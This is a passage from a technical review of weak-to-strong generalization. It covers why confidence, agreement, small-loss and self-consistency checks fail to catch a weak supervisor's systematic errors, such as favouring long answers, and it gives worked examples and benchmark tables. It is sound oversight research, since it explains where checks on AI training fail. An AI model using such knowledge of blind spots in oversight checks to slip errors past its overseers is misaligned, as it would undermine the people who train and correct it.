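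Misfit can also indicate a loss in accuracy instead of a gain. When Charikar and colleagues had the model with better features supervise the one with worse features, misfit matched the loss in accuracy. The same happened when they kept the larger network as the student but gave both models very little pretraining data, because the larger network then learned worse features than the smaller one. In these cases the student was failing to fit correct labels.

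Li and Cai construct two cases with the same supervisor, student and weak labels, and a misfit of 1 in both. Only the truth differs, yet the student gains 3 in one case and loses 1 in the other. A large misfit therefore indicates a gain only if there is reason to think that the student can represent the truth. If the misfit is zero, the student is giving the supervisor's answers and has gained nothing.

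The theorem does not cover classification, where labels are categories instead of scores. It also does not cover fine-tuning a whole network, where the set of models being searched is generally not convex.

### What stops a capable student from copying

A large network can probably represent most of a small network's errors. If the large network also had unlimited labels and fitted them as closely as possible, $Pe$ would be close to $e$ and the gain would be close to zero. Real students do gain, so something must keep them from fitting the labels that closely.

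A shortage of labels may be one factor. In *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026) studied a supervisor and student that are both linear models with the same *p* adjustable weights. The student trains until it fits *m* weak labels exactly. If *m* is at least *p*, only the supervisor's own weights fit, so the student does no better than the supervisor. With fewer labels, many sets of weights fit, and the student ends up with the smallest set, which loses some of the supervisor's errors along with some of what the supervisor got right.

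The student becomes more accurate than its supervisor if it loses more of the supervisor's error than of the truth. This can happen because the student retains features that vary a lot between inputs better than features that vary little, so errors in the latter tend to disappear. If all features vary equally, truth and error shrink together and the student doesn't improve on the supervisor. Training on very few labels doesn't usually help either, because the student then loses too much of the truth.

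Stopping training early has a similar effect. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Strong Model?*, analysed linear students that see each example once and learn the features that vary most before the rest. They found that a student takes on the supervisor's error in full in the features it has learned, but only a small part of it in the others. Longer training therefore passes on more of the error. In their simulations the student did best after an intermediate amount of training, which fits the rise and fall in accuracy that Burns and colleagues saw in reward modelling.

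That result assumes that the truth depends on only a few leading features, that both models could represent it, and that the supervisor errs only because its training was short. Wu and colleagues also consider a supervisor that can't represent some part of the truth that the student could. The student then does worse than if it had trained on true labels, and no number of weak labels closes the gap.

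Regularization, which discourages a model from fitting its data too closely, can also keep a student from taking over errors. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied ridge regression, a form of linear regression with a penalty on large weights. If the supervisor's penalty was too small, a student with a suitable penalty can outperform it, though further conditions apply when the student has more features than labels. If the supervisor's penalty was already ideal or too large, the student never does better. To outperform a well-tuned supervisor, the student needs a different kind of penalty that suits the task better, which Moniri and Hassani suggest could come from its architecture or from pretraining.

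None of these barriers seems very useful against a simple bias such as a preference for long answers. They mostly remove errors that come from noise in the supervisor's training or depend on minor features. Length varies widely between answers, so a student would probably learn the preference early, from few examples, and despite a moderate penalty. This is consistent with how quickly Burns and colleagues' students learned errors on the longest prompts.

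Pretraining may protect a student better, because it can favour correct answers specifically. Moniri and Hassani model a task with an easy part that is specific to the task and a hard part that many tasks share. The supervisor learns only the easy part. A pretrained student already has features for the hard part, so it can learn the easy part from the supervisor and keep its own knowledge of the hard part.

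In EleutherAI's Bayesian description, the labels favour the supervisor's rule, but the student starts with a higher prior probability on the true one. Suppose, for illustration, that the student assigns probability only to these two rules, allows a one-in-ten chance under either that a label is a slip, and starts with odds of a million to one in favour of the true rule. Labels on which the rules agree leave the odds unchanged, but each systematic error is nine times as likely under the supervisor's rule. Seven such errors are enough to reverse the odds, because 9⁷ is about 4.8 million.

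Real students are more resistant to supervisor errors than the two-rule case suggests. The students in Burns and colleagues' experiments saw far more than seven errors and usually fell well short of copying them all. A small language model's mistakes don't follow a single rule that the student has already learned, and a network doesn't weigh hypotheses so neatly. But a human bias described thousands of times in the student's training data might be much closer to the two-rule case.

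### When the supervisor relies on a misleading cue

Liu and colleagues give a more detailed account of one kind of systematic error, in which the supervisor relies on cues such as the background of a photograph. In their linear model, the supervisor's features mix the object with its background, while the student's features partly separate the two. Both the supervisor and the student could represent the truth, but the supervisor errs because it learned from a limited number of noisy labels.

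Let *a* be the share of unusual cases, such as cows on sand, in the supervisor's training data, *b* their share in the student's data, and *t* their share in the test. The result is simplest when the student has plenty of weak labels and its background features have nothing in common with the supervisor's. Up to a shared constant, the errors are then

$$\text{supervisor: } p + D(t-a)^2 \qquad \text{student: } 1 + D(b-a)^2$$

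where *D* measures how different the usual and unusual backgrounds are, and *p*, which is at least 2, grows with the number of background features in the supervisor's representation.

Suppose *p* is 2, *D* is 20, and the test is balanced, so *t* is 0.5. A supervisor trained with 40% unusual cases has an error of 2.2. If the student's data also has 40% unusual cases, the student's error is 1. If it has 10%, the student's error is 2.8, which is worse than its supervisor's.

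The mix of backgrounds matters because this student cannot represent how the supervisor's scores depend on background, so it averages those scores over the backgrounds in its own data. The supervisor is a regression, so its predictions are most reliable near the average of the data it was fitted to. The student's averaging is centered near that point when its mix of backgrounds matches the supervisor's.

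Liu and colleagues then tested five pretrained image networks, training only the final layer of each. They used four datasets, in which the cue was the background behind a bird, an animal or an object, or the link between a person's age and gender. Unusual cases made up at most 5% of each original training set.

When the supervisor was trained on balanced data, students gained more as their own data became more balanced. When it was trained on the original skewed data, students gained if their data had the same skew, but the gain shrank as the researchers added unusual cases. Collecting balanced data is a standard remedy for misleading cues, but in the second case it gave students more examples of the kind that the supervisor labels badly.

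The proposed remedy, retraining the student on the examples where it is most confident, improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons. The mean relative improvement ranged from 4.3% on the age-and-gender data to 11.7% on the object data. For the group of images with the worst accuracy, the mean relative improvement reached 21.1% on the bird data. The other three comparisons all paired a skewed supervisor with balanced student data.

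The retraining also uses a loss that penalizes confident disagreement with a label less severely. When the supervisor was skewed and the student's data balanced, this loss added only 0.5 to 1 percentage point to average accuracy, while selecting confident examples added 2.7 to 5.1 points. In that setting, the selection tended to drop unusual cases, which moved the student's data mix back towards the supervisor's. The method therefore works partly by avoiding cases the supervisor is likely to get wrong, rather than by learning the right answers to them.

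The theory covers a fairly mild kind of systematic error. In its formulas, both errors shrink towards zero as the supervisor gets more true labels, because nothing prevents it from learning the truth. The long-answer supervisor has learned a wrong rule, and more data of the same sort would not correct it. The experiments come closer to that case, because a supervisor trained on almost no unusual images has little in its data to correct its reliance on the background cue.

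### Must a strong enough student copy everything?

If a student becomes more capable without limit, the functions it can represent should eventually include its supervisor. In the projection calculation, $Pe$ then equals $e$ and the gain is zero. Zeinalpour and Najafi prove a version of this for linear models, where a student with enough features and enough weak labels reproduces its supervisor exactly.

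*Weak-To-Strong Generalization*, a Bayesian analysis posted on LessWrong in November 2025, accepts this conclusion but argues that the limit is further off than it seems. A student can have all the supervisor's hypotheses and still be unable to imitate it. Suppose the supervisor is undecided between "always heads" and "always tails", and samples afresh for each label. Its labels will look like fair coin flips. A student with only the same two hypotheses can't imitate this, because it also needs the hypothesis of a fair coin. The post compares this to emulating an old games console, which takes a much more powerful machine than the console.

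One reader objected that the example was unfair, because a supervisor with those two hypotheses would produce either all heads or all tails. The author conceded that the example was badly chosen and offered another. Suppose 90% of a supervisor's samples show good behaviour and 10% show bad, and the samples are independent, as they are with a language model. To imitate the supervisor, a student needs a hypothesis that predicts the 90–10 mixture. If the student can choose only between "good" and "bad", "good" fits best, and the student ends up better than its supervisor.

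The reply works for that case, but the errors in it are random. Whether a sample is bad doesn't depend on the input, so the student can do no better than treat the bad ones as noise. The long-answer supervisor makes the same error every time it marks the same answer. A student can imitate it with the single rule "correct or long" instead of a mixture, and that rule is surely among a capable student's hypotheses. The coin argument therefore gives a reason to expect students to resist random errors, but almost none to expect them to resist simple systematic ones.

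The strongest evidence against the limit argument is that larger GPT-4 students copied less than smaller ones. But the argument applies only when the number of labels grows with the student, and those students trained only briefly. With few labels, a larger student's better knowledge of the truth can easily outweigh its greater ability to represent errors. Roughly as the limit argument predicts, a large study of language models by Busbridge and colleagues (2025), cited by Zeinalpour and Najafi, found that too many supervisor labels eventually removed the student's advantage, even when the student was much more capable.

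Extra skill at learning can also make a student perform worse before the limit. In an Alignment Forum discussion of Burns and colleagues' results, one commenter pointed out that if people rely on a student's own inclinations to correct a supervisor's systematic mistakes, a student that gets better at learning how the supervisor generalises may do worse. According to the LessWrong analysis, imitation would also be easier for a student whose pretraining data included many of the weak model's outputs, because it would already have learned what that model's outputs look like.

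Together, the theory and experiments make the limit argument convincing for a fixed supervisor with consistent errors, unlimited labels and a student that keeps trying to fit those labels better. They don't show how many labels a student needs before it takes over an error, and the number probably varies greatly between errors.

The analysis on LessWrong proposes to avoid the limit by capping the supervisor's total influence. Giving every label less weight only slows the imitation, so the weights must fall from one label to the next, fast enough that their sum stays finite. In the two-rule example, the true rule would stay ahead for good if all the errors together could not shift the odds by more than a million to one. The cap is hard to choose. If it is too low, the student also learns too little from the correct labels. A safe value depends on how strongly the student favoured the truth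 to begin with, which can't be determined from the weak labels.

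## Why do confidence, agreement and loss checks pass these errors?

An overseer who can't stop a student from copying wrong labels could try to remove those labels before training. Confidence, agreement and small-loss checks are ways to do this without knowing the true answers. They can work well on random errors, but they all measure how predictable a label is, and a supervisor that follows a mistaken rule produces wrong labels that are very predictable.

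### What the checks measure

A confidence check relies on the supervisor being less sure when it is wrong, and an agreement check relies on separate attempts rarely going wrong in the same way. A small-loss check relies on the student having a higher loss on wrong labels. The loss on a weak label is

$$\ell = -\ln \hat{p}(\tilde{y} \mid x)$$

where $\hat{p}$ is the probability that the student gives to that label.

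All three checks estimate the same quantity, $P(\tilde{y} \mid x)$, the probability of getting this label for this input. Confidence is the supervisor's own estimate of it, agreement estimates it by counting how many of several labels match, and the loss is minus the logarithm of the student's estimate. But the overseer wants to know the probability that the label is true:

$$P(y = \tilde{y} \mid x, \tilde{y})$$

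If errors are random and rarer than correct labels, both quantities rank correct labels above wrong ones. But a supervisor that follows a fixed rule always gives the same input the same label, so $P(\tilde{y} \mid x)$ is 1 for every label it assigns, right or wrong.

### The loss check in numbers

Take the exam supervisor that marks 1,000 answers and gets each mark wrong with probability 0.2. On an answer that is really correct, a student that gives "correct" a probability of *p* has an average loss of

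$$-0.8 \ln p - 0.2 \ln(1-p)$$

which is lowest at *p* = 0.8. Gui, Wang and Tian (2021), in *Towards Understanding Deep Learning from Noisy Labels with Small-Loss Criterion*, proved this in general: the network with the lowest expected loss gives each label exactly the probability with which the supervisor gives it. The student's loss is therefore −ln 0.8, or 0.22, on every right mark and −ln 0.2, or 1.61, on every wrong one. If 200 marks are wrong, dropping the 200 with the highest loss removes all of them.

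The long-answer supervisor also gets 200 marks wrong, but because it marks every long answer correct. A student can learn to predict "correct" for long answers with near certainty and to give short answers their proper marks. The student's loss then goes to zero on both right and wrong marks, so dropping 200 marks is no better than a random cut. The cut removes about 40 wrong marks and 160 right ones, which leaves 160 wrong marks among the remaining 800, or 20%, as before.

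The check can easily do worse than that. The student can predict the mark on a long answer from its length alone, but to predict the mark on a short one it has to work out whether the answer is correct. While the student is still learning, its highest losses will probably be on short answers, which the supervisor always marked correctly. If the check drops 200 short answers, 200 of the remaining 800 marks are wrong, or 25%. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) reports a similar problem on a set of skin images with 20% instance-dependent noise. In two of the rarer classes, correct labels had higher losses than most of the wrong labels in the dataset.

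This can happen even if the supervisor doesn't always follow its rule. Suppose it passes each long incorrect answer with probability 0.7. About 140 of the 200 such answers get a wrong mark, with a loss of 0.36, and the other 60 get a right mark, with a loss of 1.20, so the check would drop the right marks first. With two classes, this reversal happens wherever the chance of a wrong label is above 1/2.

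### Confidence and agreement

Confidence can separate random errors just as neatly. Suppose a supervisor gives the right mark a probability of 0.8 and then draws its mark at random from its own probabilities. Its right marks have a confidence of 0.8 and its wrong ones 0.2, so dropping the 200 least confident marks removes every error. (Many supervisors always give their most probable answer instead. Confidence then helps only if that probability is lower where the supervisor errs.)

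Nothing about a long answer lowers the long-answer supervisor's confidence in its mark. If its confidence is the same for every answer, the check again removes marks at random. If its confidence is 99% on long answers but only 90% on short ones, which take some judgement, the 200 least confident marks, which the check removes, are all correct, and 25% of the remaining marks are wrong.

Confidence and loss checks don't always catch the same random errors. If a marker is sure of every verdict but sometimes hits the wrong key, a confidence check will miss those errors, but a small-loss check can find them because the student can't predict them. Combining the checks can therefore help, but not against a mistaken rule that the supervisor is sure of and the student has learned.

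For the agreement check, suppose two supervisors each get 20% of 1,000 marks wrong, independently. Both are right on about 640 answers, both are wrong on 40, and they disagree on 320. If we keep only the 680 marks they agree on, about 6% of those are wrong. With three such supervisors, only about 1.5% of the unanimous marks are wrong. But two long-answer supervisors agree on all 1,000 marks, so the check removes nothing and 20% are still wrong. Adding more supervisors with the same rule would not change this.

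Asking the same model again does not catch a self-consistent error, which is a wrong answer that the model repeats in every sample.

In theory, several labels per input can reveal the supervisors' error rates without any true labels. *InstanT* (2023) proves that with two classes, two labels are too few and three can be enough. Each kind of input has three unknowns: how often the true answer is "yes", and the error rate for each of the two true answers. Two labels provide only two independent numbers, how often a label is "yes" and how often both are. A third label provides the missing number. For *C* classes, *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning* (2023) states that at least 2*C* − 1 labels are needed.

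These calculations treat the labels as independent once the true answer is fixed. Supervisors that share a rule are not independent, so three long-answer supervisors provide no more information than one. *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning* proposes generating the extra labels from an input's nearest neighbours. But the neighbours of a long answer may well be long too, and their labels would then come from the same mistaken rule.

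### Two exams with the same marks

A better formula would not solve the problem if it still used only the inputs and the supervisor's output, because these can be the same whether the supervisor is right or wrong. Imagine two exams with the same 1,000 answers and the same marks from the supervisor. In exam A, the supervisor wrongly passes 200 long answers. In exam B, the examiners give full credit for detailed working, so every long answer deserves to pass and all the marks are right.

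The supervisor does the same thing in both exams, so the answers, marks, stated probabilities and repeated samples are identical, and so is any score computed from them. The 200 marks are wrong in exam A and right in exam B, so whether a score flags them or passes them, it is wrong in one of the exams. Collecting more marks doesn't help, because the two exams would still produce the same data. Misfit is also the same in both exams, because it is computed from the weak labels and the student's predictions.

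Choosing the simpler explanation to break the tie would favor exam B, because one rule accounts for both the true marks and the supervisor's, while exam A needs two.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes much the same difficulty in inferring people's goals from their behaviour. A person's behaviour fits any set of goals, given a suitable account of how the person pursues them. For example, the person might want what they choose, or might want the reverse and be consistently bad at getting it. Preferring simple explanations doesn't rule these out, because they are among the simplest that fit. The paper concludes that an observer needs assumptions that don't come from the behaviour itself.

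Im and Grigas used a pair of worlds like these to prove their worst-case limit for instance-dependent noise. Each world has three possible inputs. One is always positive, one is always negative, and only the third differs between the worlds. If the two error rates for any input can total at most 0.4, the third input is positive 62.5% of the time in one world and 37.5% in the other. The supervisor mislabels a fifth of the third input's positives in the first world and a fifth of its negatives in the second. Half of that input's labels are then positive in both worlds, so a learner can only guess which world it is in. The other two inputs don't help, because their noise can differ from the noise on the third. For any method, the expected error in at least one such world exceeds the best possible by 0.4/16, or 2.5 percentage points.

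Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, derived a sharper limit from what they call relative signal strength. With two classes, the strength at an input *x* is

$$\max\left\{\frac{\tilde{\eta}(x) - \tfrac{1}{2}}{\eta(x) - \tfrac{1}{2}},\ 0\right\}$$

where η is the probability that the true label is positive and η̃ the probability that the weak label is. For the random exam supervisor, a correct answer has η = 1 and η̃ = 0.8, so the strength is 0.3/0.5, or 0.6, and it is the same for incorrect answers. The long-answer supervisor has a strength of 1 on the 800 answers it marks properly and 0 on the other 200. Its average strength is higher, at 0.8, but a learner can make up for weak signal with more data and can't make up for zero signal.

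If a share ε of inputs has little or no signal, Zhu and colleagues prove that no method using only noisy labels can guarantee an excess error below

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{K}\right)\varepsilon$$

where *K* is the number of classes. With two classes and ε = 0.2, the limit is 10%. Simply training on the noisy labels as if they were clean guarantees an excess error of at most about 20%, given enough data and a student that can represent the best predictor of the weak labels. In the worst case, then, even the most elaborate method could only halve the error, unless it uses some further information.

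These are worst-case results, and the checks can still work well if their assumptions hold. But noisy labels alone may not be enough to tell whether they do. *Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning under a Structural Causal Model* (2021) makes this point about several common assumptions, including an upper limit on the error rate. *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026) explains that even when noise depends only on the true class, the error rates can't be determined without assumptions about the data.

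### When the small-loss check provably works

Gui and colleagues proved that right labels have lower loss than wrong ones under three conditions:

- The noise is class-conditional.
- Each class keeps its own label more often than it gets any other label, and more often than any other class gets that label.
- The comparison is between examples with the same weak label.

The order can hold even if the student is imperfect. With the random exam supervisor, it holds as long as the student's probabilities are within 0.3 of the ideal ones, because the ideal 0.8 can then fall no lower than 0.5 and the ideal 0.2 can rise no higher than 0.5. When Gui and colleagues broke the second condition by switching half or more of the labels in each class to one particular wrong class, some wrong labels had lower losses than right ones.

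These conditions can mislead when the noise isn't class-conditional, as with the long-answer supervisor. Its average error rates, 40% on incorrect answers and zero on correct ones, satisfy the second condition. Its loss is 0 on both wrong and right passes, but someone who knew only the averages would expect 0.92 on the wrong passes and 0 on the right ones, and would conclude that the check must work.

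According to Song and colleagues, small-loss methods rely on networks learning simple, general patterns before they memorise individual wrong labels. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (Han, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves that this happens in a two-layer image network. Each input has one part that indicates its true class and another that is random and specific to that input. A wrong label contradicts the informative part, so the network can fit it only by memorising the random part, which takes longer. At the end of the early stage, the loss is at most ln 2 (about 0.69) on every right label and at least ln 2 on every wrong one. In a test on two classes of photographs with 20% of labels flipped, a larger network's accuracy on the wrong labels first dropped and later rose to 100%, as the theory predicts.

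The proof covers only random flips, and Han and colleagues list noise that depends on the input as future work. It would be hard to extend the proof to a length rule. Length is a pattern that many inputs share, so a network can fit the long-answer supervisor's errors without memorising anything. Networks tend to learn simple patterns first, which makes the check less effective here because the mistaken rule is one of those patterns. Song and colleagues describe methods such as Co-teaching, in which two networks choose low-loss examples for each other so that neither reinforces its own early mistakes. This shouldn't help much here, since both networks would learn the length rule.

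Some instance-dependent noise is harmless to a learner with enough data. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) proves that the best classifier for the noisy labels can also be the best one for the true labels. This holds when the chance of a flip varies between inputs but is the same for both true classes and always below 1/2. Blurred photographs might roughly meet these conditions. The long-answer supervisor doesn't, because it errs in only one direction and always on the same answers.

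### What a pretrained student adds

The argument from the two exams doesn't apply when a strong student's disagreement with the supervisor comes from pretraining, because the disagreement then isn't computed from the inputs and weak labels alone. A pretrained language model has been trained on textbooks and worked solutions, whose content depended partly on which answers are actually correct. If the student classifies a long answer as wrong before it has seen any weak labels, and the supervisor passed that answer, the disagreement is evidence about the truth.

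The objection is correct, and the signal can be quite strong. Suppose a student starts out 75% accurate on every kind of answer, about as accurate as Goel and colleagues' students were before training. It disagrees with 150 of the long-answer supervisor's 200 wrong marks and with 200 of the 800 right ones. Keeping only the marks it agrees with leaves 650, of which 50 are wrong. The error rate falls from 20% to less than 8%, although the overseer loses a quarter of the right marks.

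This works only if the student doesn't share the supervisor's mistake. If the student also passes every long answer and is 75% accurate on short ones, it agrees with all 200 wrong marks and rejects 150 right marks on short answers. Of the 850 marks left, nearly 24% are wrong, compared with 20% without the check.

The student's pretraining must also be relevant to the question. It is probably enough to determine whether a piece of algebra is correct, but it is less likely to show whether a particular school gives full credit for detailed working, which is the difference between exam A and exam B.

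Timing also matters because training on the weak labels gradually replaces the student's own predictions with the supervisor's. Burns and colleagues' students often learned the task before their supervisors' natural errors, so loss measured early in training should still partly distinguish those errors from correct labels. There is less time to measure it when the error is as simple as a rule about length. *Handling Label Noise via Instance-Level Difficulty Modeling and Dynamic Optimization* (2025) likewise found that, with 40% instance-dependent noise, loss distinguished clean labels well only early in training.

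It is therefore safest to record the student's loss before the student trains on any weak labels. Scoring each label with a copy of the student trained on the other labels prevents the copy from memorising that label, but the copy can still learn the mistaken rule from the rest.

An overseer can also use pretraining without filtering any labels. Zhu and colleagues trained only a linear classifier on image features that a network had learned without labels, and they didn't correct for label noise. This gave the best results at the time on a benchmark of human labelling errors. Because the features are fixed and the classifier is linear, the student can represent fewer of the supervisor's errors.

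All of this depends on pretraining having taught the student the truth. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small language models from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared once with a right solution and once with a wrong one. He compared the probability of the right solution with the total probability of all the wrong solutions his error generator could produce. A model with no preference would give the right solution 50% of the combined probability.

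When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters preferred the right solution in 59% of comparisons. When the errors followed one consistent false rule, it did so in about 49%. With another kind of false rule, which changed only one step of each solution, the figure was 55.6%. Krestnikov has no tested explanation for the difference. The frequency of the errors also mattered a great deal. When 80% of the examples followed a consistent false rule, the models preferred the false solution in 90% of comparisons.

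These models were tiny and were trained only on the training problems, so they provide only indirect evidence about large pretrained students. Still, they suggest that a student may not disagree with a mistake that was common and consistent in its pretraining data.

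## How well do the checks perform when the errors are systematic?

Real supervisors make both random and systematic errors, so a check can remove many wrong labels and still leave the most harmful ones. Tests therefore need to measure how many wrong labels remain and how well the student performs after training.

### Small-loss checks

The worst results for small-loss checks come from label noise designed to defeat them. *BadLabel* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2024) used an algorithm to choose which labels in a dataset to make wrong. People who label photographs tend to make mistakes near the boundary between two classes, for instance on a dog that looks like a cat. BadLabel instead mislabels clusters of similar, unambiguous images, far from any boundary. Networks learn these wrong labels before the right ones, so after a few passes through the data the wrong labels have the lower loss.

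The researchers tested 11 existing methods for learning from noisy labels, published between 2018 and 2022. These included Co-teaching, which uses two networks, and DivideMix, which sorts the training images into a low-loss and a high-loss group, discards the high-loss group's labels, and then trains on both groups. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10's true test labels after training with 40% of the labels wrong. Robust DivideMix is the researchers' proposed fix.

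| Method | Uniform noise | Instance-dependent noise | BadLabel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 79.9% | 78.9% | 58.8% |
| Co-teaching | 84.8% | 73.4% | 56.8% |
| DivideMix | 95.1% | 85.8% | 58.4% |
| Robust DivideMix | 94.8% | 89.7% | 86.7% |

DivideMix beat plain training by about 15 points under uniform noise and 7 under instance-dependent noise, but did no better than plain training under BadLabel. Co-teaching did worse than plain training even under instance-dependent noise. Under BadLabel, the best of the 11 methods reached only 66.3%. With 20% of labels wrong, the damage was smaller, and DivideMix beat plain training by 8 points.

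Robust DivideMix relies on a second property of BadLabel's wrong labels. Their loss is low early in training, but when every label is shifted slightly in the direction that raises its loss, the loss on wrong labels rises above the loss on right ones. The method uses this once, near the start, to pick out a set of mostly correct labels. It then goes back to sorting by ordinary loss, but updates the sorting only when the losses fall clearly into two groups.

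This worked well on CIFAR-10 with 40% BadLabel noise, but less well in other tests. On CIFAR-100 with the same noise, Robust DivideMix reached 46.6%, compared with 42.7% for DivideMix and 58.6% for the best older method. It also did 7 points worse than DivideMix on CIFAR-10 when the noise swapped particular pairs of classes. The repair uses only the inputs and the noisy labels, so it can't be a general solution. It depends on wrong labels being more fragile than right ones, which nobody has shown for errors like a preference for long answers.

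DivideMix handled natural human errors much better. Zhang and colleagues also tested it on the CIFAR-10 labels that Wei and colleagues collected from online workers, using a version in which 40.2% of the labels were wrong. Its accuracy was 92.6%, far above its score under BadLabel and well above its score under artificial instance-dependent noise.

That result is less reassuring than it looks, because the errors in these labels resemble individual slips more than a rule that the workers shared. Wei and colleagues had three workers label each image, and in this version of the labels they gave an image a wrong label if any of the three made a mistake. Each worker was wrong on about 18% of images. If they had all been wrong on the same images, 18% of the labels would be wrong, and if they had erred independently, about 45% would be. The actual figure is 40%, which is much closer to independence,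 and on a typical mislabelled image only one of the three workers was wrong.

Small-loss checks can also fail on noise that nobody designed to defeat them. In *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*, Co-teaching was tested on skin images with 20% instance-dependent noise. Early in training, it discarded every correct label in two classes, and its accuracy on those classes was zero. In most other classes, it kept the correct labels but also many wrong ones.

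Loss-based checks miss some errors partly because they measure loss at a single point in training. *Handling Label Noise via Instance-Level Difficulty Modeling and Dynamic Optimization* counts how often the student's prediction differs from the label throughout training. With 40% instance-dependent noise on CIFAR-10, this count separated right from wrong labels better than loss did. After 60 passes through the data, one loss cut-off selected labels that were 79% correct, compared with 60% in the whole dataset, but it found only 18% of the correct labels. Counting disagreements helps when the student takes a while to memorise a wrong label, but it should help much less when the student learns to predict the error almost at once.

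Fewer tests use mistakes made by models. *Calibrating Pre-trained Language Classifiers on LLM-generated Noisy Labels via Iterative Refinement* (2025) still described the noise in labels from language models as largely unexplored. In one of the more useful tests, Xu and colleagues tried Co-teaching on their skin-lesion images, mixing 5,000 of BiomedCLIP's labels with varying numbers of clean expert labels.

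With 50 clean labels or fewer, Co-teaching did slightly worse than plain training (an AUROC of 0.55–0.56, compared with 0.58–0.59). With 1,000 clean labels it did much better (0.755, compared with 0.624), probably because a student with enough clean labels learns the real task well enough for BiomedCLIP's mistakes to stand out. But a student trained on the 1,000 clean labels alone reached 0.854, so it would have been better to discard BiomedCLIP's labels. The benefit of Co-teaching may also be smaller than the gap between 0.755 and 0.624, because plain training on the same numbers of labels reached 0.733 in another of the paper's experiments.

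### Asking the same model again

An agreement check needs the fewest resources when it asks one model the same question several times. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied the errors that this version can't catch. They recorded a model's most likely answer to each question and, if it was wrong, sampled 15 more answers with some randomness. They counted the error as self-consistent if all 16 answers meant the same thing, and as inconsistent otherwise. A separate language model judged whether two answers had the same meaning, so differences in wording didn't count as disagreement.

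They measured how common these errors are in nine Qwen and Llama models, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, on science questions from SciQ and trivia questions from TriviaQA. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more, so a larger share of their errors is the kind that repeated sampling misses. For example, if a small model makes 300 inconsistent and 100 self-consistent errors, and a large one makes 50 and 100, that share rises from a quarter to two-thirds.

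Tan and colleagues then tested several ways of detecting errors:

- **Token probability** averages the (log) probabilities that the model gave to the words of its answer.
- **Self-assessment** asks the model whether its answer is true, and uses the probability it gives to "true".
- **Semantic entropy** samples ten answers, groups those that mean the same, and measures how widely the answers spread over the groups. It is zero if they all mean the same.
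- **A trained probe**, here a small neural network, learns from answers already marked as right or wrong.

Each test contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers, and the wrong answers in each test were all of one kind. The first two columns of figures in the table give the AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ. The last column gives the AUROC range for self-consistent errors across four models and both question sets.

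| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors | Self-consistent errors, all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Self-assessment | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe trained on the other set of questions | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.69–0.79 |
| Probe trained on the same set of questions | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.75–0.86 |

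Semantic entropy went from being the best of the three untrained detectors to performing at roughly chance. This is almost true by definition, because the researchers selected errors for which repeated answers all meant the same thing, and semantic entropy measures how much the meaning varies. Nearly every self-consistent error therefore scores close to zero, while some correct answers vary a little and so seem more likely to be wrong.

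The other rows are more informative because the researchers didn't use token probability, self-assessment or internal activations to select the errors. The detectors based on these signals all got worse too. The probes, which use the activations, lost about as much as the other two, but they started higher and stayed well above chance. So the model's activations still contain some evidence that a self-consistent error is wrong, although detecting it requires answers that someone has already marked as right or wrong.

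How much these errors matter depends on how common they are among the answers a check would keep. *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that in some datasets, nearly half of the answers a model repeated with identical meaning were wrong. In a much larger audit by Ding (2026), *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, 53 graduate students drew 265,000 answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, taking 50 samples per question. Some of the questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each.

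Suppose an overseer takes the most common answer to each GPQA question and keeps it only if at least 80% of the samples agree. Ding's figures show what the check would achieve:

| Model | Answers kept | Wrong, all answers | Wrong, kept answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 50% | 60% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 62% | 48% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, reasoning step by step | 59% | 42% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 77% | 52% | 48% |

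The check always helped, but by very different amounts. It would have removed about 60% of the wrong answers from GPT-4.1 mini when it reasoned step by step, and less than 30% of those from the full GPT-4.1. The larger model's answers agreed with each other more often than the mini model's, but were no more accurate on these questions. Ding suggests that training after pretraining may have concentrated the larger model's probability on one answer without making that answer more likely to be right, but the audit didn't test this.

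Agreement predicted correctness better on AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, than on GPQA, where each question has four options. The rank correlation between agreement and correctness was 0.31 to 0.59 on AIME and 0.20 to 0.38 on GPQA. A model that can't solve a problem will usually give varied answers when there are a thousand possibilities, but it can much more easily repeat the same plausible wrong answer when there are only four.

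GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and newer models get far fewer of these questions wrong, so the error rates are out of date. But a smaller test of newer Claude models found similar overconfidence in the most capable one. On 50 GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 mini's stated confidence and self-assessment predicted correctness no better than agreement, although a sample this small could hide a moderate difference.

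Drawing more samples doesn't help if the model favours a particular wrong answer. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, used Ding's data to estimate how much of the agreement on wrong answers comes from such preferences. For each question, they used some batches of samples to estimate how strongly GPT-4.1 models favoured each wrong answer. They then simulated another batch, drawing each sample independently according to those preferences. The simulation reproduced 81–93% of the agreement in wrong batches on GPQA and 59–78% on AIME. For five open models, sampled slightly differently, it reproduced practically all of the agreement.

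Independent samples from a model can still agree on the wrong answer. If a model gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time and the right answer 40% of the time, the majority answer from 100 samples is wrong about 97% of the time.

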